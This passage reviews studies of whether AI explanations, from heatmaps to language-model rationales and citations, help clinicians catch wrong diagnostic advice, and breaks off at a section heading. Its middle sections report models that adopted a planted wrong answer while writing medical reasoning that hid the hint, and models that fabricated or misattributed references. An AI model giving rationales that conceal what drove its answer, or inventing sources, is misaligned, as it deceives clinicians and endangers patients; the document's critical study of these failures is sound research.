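A trial published in 2024 compared two ways of explaining chest X-ray advice. In the trial, 220 physicians read eight X-rays with the help of a fictitious tool called ChestAId. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. For each case, they opened the X-ray and saw the advice after indicating they were ready. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Physicians were randomly assigned to see either boxes marking the regions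 behind the advice or a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's image.

| | Boxes on the patient's image | Similar image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped physicians accept right advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw boxes did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant, and the trial had few wrong cases with which to detect one. Results varied much more between individual cases. When ChestAId called a normal X-ray pneumonia, 21% of physicians who saw boxes and 39% of those who saw a similar image diagnosed it correctly. When it called a rib fracture a lung nodule, the figures were 22% and 6.5%. These percentages are each based on about 30 physicians, so they mostly show how much the result depends on which errors the researchers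 choose.

Every physician in the trial saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the trial cannot show whether boxes or similar images are better than no explanation. It also cannot show how much of the poor accuracy under wrong advice was caused by that advice, because nobody read the same images without advice. Even with correct advice, only about half of the physicians identified the rib fracture.

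The researchers also measured "simple trust", which combines agreement with speed. A physician gets a high positive score for adopting the advice within seconds, a strongly negative score for quickly departing from it, and a score near zero for taking a long time to do either. Boxes produced more simple trust than similar images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as reliance without verification. Physicians did not reject wrong advice faster with boxes, as they should have if the boxes were making checking more efficient by showing them where to look. They spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice with boxes and 24 with similar images, and were wrong about three-quarters of the time with both.

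Yet these explanations gave physicians little help in spotting wrong advice. Three radiologists had drawn the boxes and picked the similar images by hand, to imitate a good system. They made boxes tighter and examples more typical when the tool's stated confidence was higher, but the software had assigned that confidence at random. A neat box was as likely to accompany wrong advice as right advice. The ChestAId trial mostly gave clinicians no clue beyond the X-ray itself, unlike the study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians had a clue but failed to use it.

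### Studies in which explanations raised accuracy

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. All of the radiologists saw the same AI scores, and about half, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesion images and the share of clear images judged correctly, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. The radiologists who saw heatmaps took no longer than those who didn't.

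Radiologists found 90.4% of lesions both with and without heatmaps. Their accuracy improved only on images without lesions, where the published figures imply that the share judged correctly rose from about 68% to 77%.

The result looks different again when divided by whether the AI was right. Radiologists with heatmaps followed correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%), but they overruled wrong predictions less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, having missed two with lesions and raised three false alarms. From these figures one can work out how many images the average radiologist judged correctly:

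| AI prediction | Images | Correct without heatmaps | Correct with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| Wrong | 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| All | 50 | 35.5 | 39.5 |

The heatmaps worked almost entirely by getting radiologists to stop overruling an AI that was usually right. This is a real benefit, since each false alarm avoided may spare someone a CT scan, but it is not error detection. The drop in overruling is based on only five images and may be an accident of the cases, so it would be rash to conclude that heatmaps did harm there. The figures don't support the idea that they helped, either.

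The AI errors that radiologists failed to correct were mainly false alarms. To find 90.4% of lesions, the radiologists must have caught at least about two-thirds of the lesions the AI missed, so the radiologists with heatmaps could have rejected at most about 40% of its false alarms. A radiologist can find a missed lesion by reading the X-ray as usual, but to reject a false alarm they must decide that a highlighted shadow is not a lesion, and the highlighting may make that harder.

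Hatherley and colleagues rely on this experiment in their defence of post hoc explanations. They quote the paper's statement that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, and take it to show that explanations can help users tell right outputs from wrong ones. The statement fits a parallel experiment with factory workers, but in the radiologists' figures, those with heatmaps were less likely to overrule wrong predictions.

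Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reported a smaller gain with a richer explanation. Their model had learned from features that dermatologists had marked on images of moles and melanomas. It named the feature it was most confident about and showed its location. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with the model's prediction alone and later with the explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

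Every dermatologist saw the prediction alone first, so they had already seen the lesions when the explanations appeared. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that memory produced the gain. Practice with the task or more care the second time could still have contributed. A group that saw the prediction alone both times would have shown whether they did.

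Unusually, the study tracked the dermatologists' eyes, which bears on whether clinicians look at what the AI shows them. With explanations on the screen, they made an average of 22.7 fixations (pauses of the gaze) when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. It isn't clear whether disagreement led to closer looking or the reverse, but errors that a dermatologist had already accepted would tend to get less attention. Eye movements in cases where the model was wrong did not differ significantly between the two phases.

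*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant, even though the heatmap had the advantage of coming third.

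### Nonsense explanations and falling confidence

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test that kept the AI's prediction and changed only the explanation, whereas the experiments above changed the prediction and let the explanation follow. The explanations were feature scores, and for ten cases the researchers shuffled which features were paired with which contributions to the dose. For instance, a genuine explanation might attribute a higher dose to high blood glucose before breakfast, while a shuffled one might attribute it to a normal kidney test. Experts checked that no shuffled item happened to describe a rare but plausible situation. Clinicians chose a dose alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the AI's dose and the shuffled explanation, without being told that the explanation was nonsense.

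Because the suggested dose stays the same, this design can show whether clinicians read explanations at all. If they accept a dose just as readily when its explanation makes no sense, the explanation isn't influencing that decision. The design doesn't measure error detection, though, because a clinician who rejects a dose over a nonsensical explanation may be rejecting a good dose. The study's outcome measure also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it can fall when clinicians feel less sure but choose the same dose. Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong doses would require pairing both right and wrong doses with both sound and shuffled explanations.

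Confidence and decisions did not change together in a small study of genetic diagnosis from photographs. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify five syndromes from children's faces. Each recorded a first answer, saw the AI's prediction, and answered again. Thirteen of them also saw a heatmap and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered to the prediction. The study was designed so that the AI was wrong on about a third of the 18 faces.

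When the AI was wrong, geneticists without explanations lost a net 21.3 correct answers per 100 and those with explanations lost 20.5, which is practically the same. However, confidence fell more with explanations, by 0.154 against 0.056 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the AI was right, confidence rose more with explanations (0.409 against 0.296). These differences are uncertain with so few people, but they are what we would expect if explanations made geneticists uneasy about wrong predictions without giving them enough reason to reject those predictions.

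For example, one face was that of a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave a probability of 89.5% to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, a clue to the right diagnosis because they often look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team thought that few clinicians would know this and that the highlighting might have distracted them. Geneticists who saw the heatmap became less confident in the wrong diagnosis, but their accuracy on this face fell more than that of the group without explanations. In written comments, seven of 11 geneticists who had seen explanations described the tools as unhelpful, and two said they had not known how to use them.

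### How often the AI was wrong, and in what way

Reviews of this literature seem more encouraging than these experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt prominently with explanations or displays of uncertainty. These features improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy in 38 of the 53. In 22, the format mattered, and some explanations added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. The two counts overlap but need not conflict, because average accuracy and over-reliance can rise together.

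Three of the experiments compared an aid with no aid and published enough detail to separate the results for good and bad advice. The table gives the difference the aid made, in percentage points. The outcome measures vary, and the figures for the geneticists are differences in the net share of answers corrected.

| Experiment | How often the advice was bad | Effect of the aid with good advice | Effect of the aid with bad advice |
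|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | One biased score in 3 of 6 AI cases | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | 5 of 50 images | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Sümer and colleagues | About a third of faces | −4.4 | +0.8 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the three studies concerns cases where the advice was good. None of them showed that the aid helped when the advice was bad.

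The overall gain in accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the lung lesion experiment, nine in ten predictions were right, so the benefit of following them far outweighed any other effect, and the raw share of correct answers rose by eight percentage points. If the AI had been wrong half the time and the radiologists had behaved in the same way, the gain would have been only 1.4 points. It would have become a loss if the AI had been wrong on more than about 58% of images, though no hospital would keep such an AI. The calculation is only a guide, because radiologists who noticed that the AI was often wrong would presumably have trusted it less.

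Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason for the differences. They cite an earlier study in which explanations produced a gain of only 1.5 points, which matches the JAMA trial's results with its standard model. Participants in that study also saw biased explanations, which may have lowered their trust in all the others. This is possible, but if the strange heatmaps had made clinicians warier, they should also have resisted the biased scores better, and the JAMA trial found no clear sign of that.

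The type of error explains less of these results than one might expect. An ordinary misreading often produces a heatmap over a plausible spot, so it is unsurprising that heatmaps did not help the radiologists reject wrong predictions. But Jabbour and colleagues' biased models produced heatmaps over bones, which should be the easiest errors to expose this way, and the benefit was still too small to detect. The participants also differed. The radiologists, who were best placed to interpret a heatmap, saw ordinary errors, while the blatant errors were shown to ward clinicians, most of whom did not know that such errors existed.

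Heatmaps did help people overrule wrong predictions in Senoner and colleagues' other experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. They overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions without heatmaps and 96.9% with them. Each worker also had a picture of a faultless board on the screen, and could compare a spot marked by the heatmap with the same spot on that board to see whether a part was missing. The comparison takes little expertise, and people recruited online with no factory experience gained almost as much in balanced accuracy as the workers did (6.3 points against 7.7). The radiologists had no such picture, and still had to decide what the shadow that the heatmap marked on the lung was.

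## Written explanations from language models

Unlike a heatmap, a written rationale can name the abnormality, which gives the radiologist a statement to check against the scan. But language models can also write fluent descriptions that support wrong diagnoses, so it matters how the text is generated and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### How a written rationale arises

A language model writes in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can influence the answer. Researchers call this step-by-step reasoning a chain of thought. They first asked models for it because it improved answers to complex problems, and some newer models produce it by default. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* studies DeepSeek R1, which writes a chain of thought before each response, so researchers can compare its steps with those of medical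 experts.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer is a justification and cannot have affected the answer. Physicians get this kind of explanation when they ask a chatbot why it gave a diagnosis.

The explanation can also come from a different model. In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then sent the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a version of the language model GPT-4 that accepts images, with instructions to explain the reason for the diagnosis in short bullet points and add nothing else. GPT-4V received no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis, and the instructions did not allow for disputing it. The bullet points are therefore one model's justification, based on the photograph, for another model's diagnosis.

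### Why a wrong answer can come with a convincing rationale

Most diseases share findings with other diseases, so a model can usually support a wrong diagnosis with true statements. In the invented Fabry case, everything in the explanation about Sjögren's disease was correct. Xu and colleagues describe a real case in which the classifier labelled an atypical but harmless mole a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that is also common in atypical moles. The researchers found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited features that were only partly present or hard to make out. A physician who checks each bullet point against the photograph may find nothing clearly false, because the problem is what the explanation omits.

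The more often an AI gives convincing rationales for wrong answers, the less a convincing rationale should reassure a physician. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and its rationale is convincing for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, 760 right answers and 180 wrong ones would have convincing rationales, so a convincing rationale raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to only 81%. An unconvincing rationale is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 67%, but only 60 cases would have one, including just 20 of the 200 wrong answers.

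### Whether the stated reasoning drives the answer

If a model derived its answer from the steps it wrote, a flaw in the steps would be a warning about the answer, but the text alone cannot show whether it did. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers judge clinical reasoning, because scoring the steps as correct and complete does not establish that they caused the answer. To test whether they did, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

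*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that it said each step relied on. The researchers then blacked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

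The researchers take this as a sign that many of the steps were rationalisations. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A physician who hears of a fever, a stiff neck and pain in bright light will suspect meningitis, and would still suspect it without the fever. Removing one clue at a time therefore cannot show whether the model ignored that clue or used it but had enough other evidence. The paper also reports that removals helped more often than they harmed, but it calculates the rate of harm from the roughly 90 questions that each model first got right, and the rate of help from the ten or so that it first got wrong. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

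In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of questions, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. In most cases, the reader would have seen medical reasons for an answer that the model gave because of the hint. The models did not drift towards position B when given a subtler cue, in which the worked examples before a question all had the right answer in that position.

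Physicians may give a similar hint whenever they mention their own suspicion in a question. If the suspicion is wrong, the model may repeat it with a medical rationale that doesn't mention the physician's influence, and the physician would then mistake it for an independent opinion. However, the experiment tested only explicit hints, such as a statement that option B is correct. "I suspect Sjögren's" is a weaker hint, so the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the clinical problem.

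Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that such reasoning can still be faithful. The reply has some merit, since an explanation can list real reasons and still leave one out. But when the omitted reason produced the wrong answer, it is the one a physician looking for errors needs to know.

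In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning changes when the facts of a question change. They edited details in medical exam questions, such as the patient's age or the severity of an illness. In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still wrote about the acute illness and recommended the same drug as before. Across 11 openly available models, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same after 72.9% of such edits.

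Keeping the answer was usually defensible. Two physicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither the edit nor their joint judgement clearly pointed to a new answer. But if the written reasoning is the same whether or not the patient has a fever, a physician can hardly use it to check that the model took the fever into account. Some models might have taken the change into account without repeating the word, so another language model scored the reasoning by its meaning. The figure was about the same, at 74.3%.

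They also damaged the reasoning itself, for instance by deleting a step or replacing a decisive word, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of 14 models. Nine of the open models also answered questions without any written reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was less than half a point. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. A version of DeepSeek R1 ignored fewer edits (50.9%), but mainly because its answers often changed without any mention of the edit in its reasoning.

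Most of these models are small and much weaker than the ones clinicians now use, and the three commercial models in the study provided only answers. A question that a model can answer just as well without reasoning is also a poor test of what reasoning does in hard cases. Xu, Gao and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer, and note that such text could still help a reader check the answer. Two large experiments offer evidence on whether physicians notice errors in such text.

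### Radiologists with reasoning, lists and bare diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report an online experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, typing a diagnosis after reading a short description and viewing one or two CT or MRI images. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

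| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy compared with no AI, points (95% CI) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
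| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than the single diagnosis (95% CI, 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians "to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions, but their figures give little support to this explanation of the gain.

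Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The group sizes and percentages imply that they did so in 28 of 92 instances (30.4%), compared with 34 of 120 (28.3%) for the single-diagnosis group. If the reasoning exposed errors, the first figure should have been lower. Reasoning appears to help radiologists tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones only in comparison with the ranked list.

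Radiologists who saw reasoning also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). The comparison is rough because the cases were different, but radiologists who read the steps carefully would have shown the opposite pattern, if anything. The largest difference in the table from the single diagnosis is that radiologists who saw reasoning more often accepted right diagnoses whose explanations were wrong. As with the heatmaps in Senoner and colleagues' lung experiment, the benefit seems to have come from accepting good advice.

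The reasoning group also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step. One case in 20 can account for up to five points of accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they used a statistical model to adjust for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the reasoning group still did better than the single-diagnosis group (P = .016). When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's output was equally right or equally wrong in all formats, the difference was no longer significant. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 95.8% with a ranked list.

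Judging by the percentages, only eight cases qualified. The researchers fairly object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI made the most difference. With scores this high, the advice was probably right in most of the eight, so these cases could hardly show whether reasoning helps when the advice is wrong. Chance differences between the groups may also have affected the results, because nobody measured how well each radiologist did unaided. After adjustment for experience and similar characteristics, the advantage over a single diagnosis was not statistically significant (P = .081).

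Radiologists can also reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group must have scored below 80%. Most of its correct answers came from cases where the advice was right, so it can have answered correctly in at most about 37% of cases where the advice was wrong. The group rejected the wrong diagnosis in about 70% of those cases, so it must have given another wrong diagnosis after nearly half of the rejections, or more.

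Radiologists agreed with wrong advice most often, by a wide margin, when it came as a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. That could explain errors when the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Some radiologists may have just taken the top item. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may also have been more convincing than those in the other formats, since they came partly from different cases. It is hard to say how much the lists added to the errors without knowing how often unaided radiologists made the same mistakes. Radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so they do not seem to have noticed a problem with the lists.

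### Lay people and written explanations of skin diagnoses

Xu and colleagues varied the explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, which makes the explanations easier to compare. They posted a preprint in December 2025 and published the paper in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The participants were 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, and 320 medical students did the physicians' task for comparison.

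Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction and its confidence alone, or with a heatmap, similar images or GPT-4V's written explanation. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and the other half to see the output first and then reconsider after it disappeared.

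Lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and the AI was wrong on two of their 12 photographs. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the university's biomedical informatics department, Xu gives the main published figures. With written explanations, lay accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The preprint has the changes for all four displays, in percentage points:

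| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI's prediction was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in persuasiveness. Written explanations misled people most but still had the best average, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence alone, because five in six predictions were right. On these figures, written explanations would keep that advantage unless the AI was wrong on more than about 42% of photographs.

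Three dermatologists had rated each written explanation for correctness and usefulness, but its quality made little difference to how persuasive it was. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than poor heatmaps did. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation is hard to contradict, especially for someone who does not know what a specific one would look like.

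### Whether physicians resisted the wrong explanations

The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without any history or examination. The AI was wrong on two or three of the 12 photographs, and when it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. The researchers call this resilience. Zewe reports that Xu attributes it to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it.

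In this task, however, physicians had few right answers to lose, because they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases before seeing the AI's output. Lay people's accuracy started at 69.7% and fell by 21.1 percentage points, or about 30%, with wrong written explanations. If the physicians' accuracy had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped by only 3.5 points.

The sample of physicians was also small. About 38 saw written explanations, and they made about 96 decisions in which the AI's prediction was wrong. If their unaided accuracy was the same on those photographs as on the others, they would have got about 11 of these decisions right without AI. A loss of three or four right answers would match the lay people's behaviour, but no statistical test could reliably detect a loss that small.

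Accuracy also misses one of the main ways wrong advice could influence these physicians. Lay people had only two options, so one who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have been right before. But a physician who first suspects psoriasis and then switches to the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease is wrong both times, so accuracy stays the same. Measuring resilience would require comparing how often physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis with and without seeing it, as was done in the Madrid consultations.

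Physicians did not readily accept correct advice either. The AI was right on about four in five photographs, but physicians using it ranked the correct diagnosis first on only about one in three. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one about 60% of the time, up from 16.1%. Many seem to have kept their own diagnosis first and added the AI's below it. This is sensible when a physician is unsure, but it suggests caution about all of the AI's advice more than an ability to identify its errors.

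The medical students provide better evidence that expertise matters, because they saw the same kinds of photographs as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also classed participants as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right, and the share was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (95% CI, 0.4 to 13.0). But this definition includes people who reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and name another wrong disease, so part of the difference may reflect knowledge of skin disease rather than willingness to disagree with the AI. This may also explain why deferential physicians had done worse before seeing the AI's advice.

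Adding written explanations to the AI's prediction and confidence did not clearly improve physicians' accuracy. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and by 25.8 points without them, though the difference could be due to chance (P = .27). Explanations did seem to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the researchers report that this benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. A physician who is less confident when wrong might order a biopsy or refer the patient, even without knowing the correct diagnosis. For lay people, however, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

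### Seeing the explanation before deciding

Participants were more likely to be deferential when they saw the AI's output first. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, although the increases were not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, written explanations produced the largest increase, 19.0 points. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance, and an explanation could plausibly have more influence on someone who has not yet formed a view. But each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

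According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, reproduced on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, states only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Final accuracy across all photographs was about the same in both orders. Physicians' final accuracy was 2.0 points higher when they decided first (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 9.1).

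Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. Committing first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which general practitioners diagnosed computer-simulated patients. Suggested diagnoses improved accuracy when the doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

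## Whether cited references exist and support the answer

Unlike a written explanation, a citation points to evidence outside the model, but it is useful only if the cited work exists and establishes the statement it accompanies. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. An ordinary reference list often shows only whether a source exists, and not always reliably.

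### References written from memory

A language model that does not search writes a reference as it writes any other text, by repeatedly adding the word or part of a word that best fits the text so far. It may well give the correct authors, title and journal for a famous trial that appears in thousands of training documents. If the paper is obscure, the model may combine a real specialist's name and a suitable journal with an invented title. A reference like this, to a work that does not exist, is called a fabricated citation.

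Identification numbers are even harder for models to get right, because a paper's subject doesn't predict its digits. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for references on ear, nose and throat guidelines and checked all 1,947 they received. Some had a single wrong digit at the end of the DOI, the permanent number that links to an article online, so the link led to a different paper. Wrong author names often seemed to belong to people whose work appeared on the same page.

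An invented PubMed number will often belong to a real article, because PubMed has tens of millions of entries. That is probably why so many of the numbers in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* led to papers from unrelated fields.

### References found by searching

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model searches a document collection, then writes its answer from the passages it finds. The documents are real, but the answer may not follow from them. Errors can occur at four steps.

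The system first retrieves passages. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual set-up, in which software splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the chunks whose lists are closest to that of the question. These chunks may not contain the answer, since a passage about the adult dose of a drug closely resembles a question about the child's dose. Some systems search the web instead, and the model may write the query. In the invented Fabry case, a model whose working diagnosis was already Sjögren's disease might search for "Sjögren's nerve pain kidney". That search would find many genuine articles about Sjögren's and perhaps none about Fabry disease.

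Next, the system ranks the passages and gives the model only the top few. A good guideline that ranks below several health websites may never reach the model. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. For the same health questions, the overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the ordinary top five results. They relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sites.

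The choice of sources can affect whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) put 130 neurology questions to three versions of the AI search service Perplexity. Restricting the search to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the basic version and from 81% to 89% for the most advanced one. But the questions came from the academy's own guidelines, so the restriction limited the search to the sites that held the answers.

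A model's answer can mix information from its training with information from the pages it retrieved. Agnoli and colleagues describe an overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head. It included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. A model can also change a source's "may consider" to "should", or extend advice for people with diabetes to everyone.

Finally, the system may cite a source that supports only part of a statement. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The guideline quotation it attached recommended the aspirin but did not mention when to start. Some systems may write the answer first and look for matching sources afterwards, which Agnoli and colleagues consider one possible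 explanation of their results.

### Six ways a reference can fail

The failures below range from fabricated references to ones that look sound until someone reads the cited work or checks its current status.

1. The work does not exist. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, the model GLM-5.1 invented citations that were mostly registration numbers of clinical trials. A physician who looked for the trial behind a treatment claim would find nothing.
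2. The bibliographic details are wrong. A reference to a guideline on hearing loss might have the right title but one wrong digit in its DOI, so that the link opens another paper.
3. The work is irrelevant. In the Fabry case, the PubMed number led to a genuine article about another disease.
4. The work is on the right topic but does not establish the statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer from GPT-4 that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less energy.
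5. The work contradicts the statement. In another answer that Stanford HAI describes, GPT-4 stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups. The study it cited had found no support for assuming that each criterion has equal impact.
6. The work is outdated or retracted. An answer might give a blood pressure target from an old edition of a guideline after a new edition has lowered it. AI search tools also often include retracted articles without a warning.

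Irrelevant, insufficient and contradicting works all make unsupporting citations, meaning references to real works that do not establish the statement they accompany.

A clinician can spot an irrelevant work from the reference alone if its title names another disease, and may suspect an outdated one from its year. These clues are missing if the screen shows only a number or a link. A fabricated title usually looks right because the model wrote it to fit the question, so the clinician has to search for the work to discover that it doesn't exist. A wrong DOI becomes obvious once the link opens the wrong paper. But the title of a work that contradicts the statement, or doesn't support it sufficiently, may fit the statement perfectly, and then the clinician has to read the work to find the problem. A retraction notice appears on the journal's page and in PubMed, but rarely in a reference a model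 writes.

### How to measure citation quality

Auditors need one measure for the citations and another for the statements:

*Citation precision = citations that support the statement they accompany ÷ all citations*

*Statement support = statements supported by at least one of their citations ÷ all factual statements*

Suppose a model gives this four-sentence answer about Fabry disease:

| Statement | Works cited | Works that support it |
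|---|---|---|
| Fabry disease can cause burning pain in the hands and feet. | 3 | 2 |
| It can also damage the kidneys. | 1 | 1 |
| Patients receive enzyme replacement every two weeks. | 1 | 0 |
| Treatment prevents kidney failure in most patients. | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five citations support their statements, so citation precision is 60%. Two of the four statements have support, so statement support is 50%. If the developer deleted the other two citations, precision would rise to 100%, but the answer would still contain two unsupported statements.

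Published figures are hard to compare because auditors count differently. Some leave out statements with no citation, which would raise statement support in this example to two in three (67%). Names for these measures also vary. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests reports based on patient records, uses "claim-level precision" for the share of claims that the cited evidence supports.

### SourceCheckup

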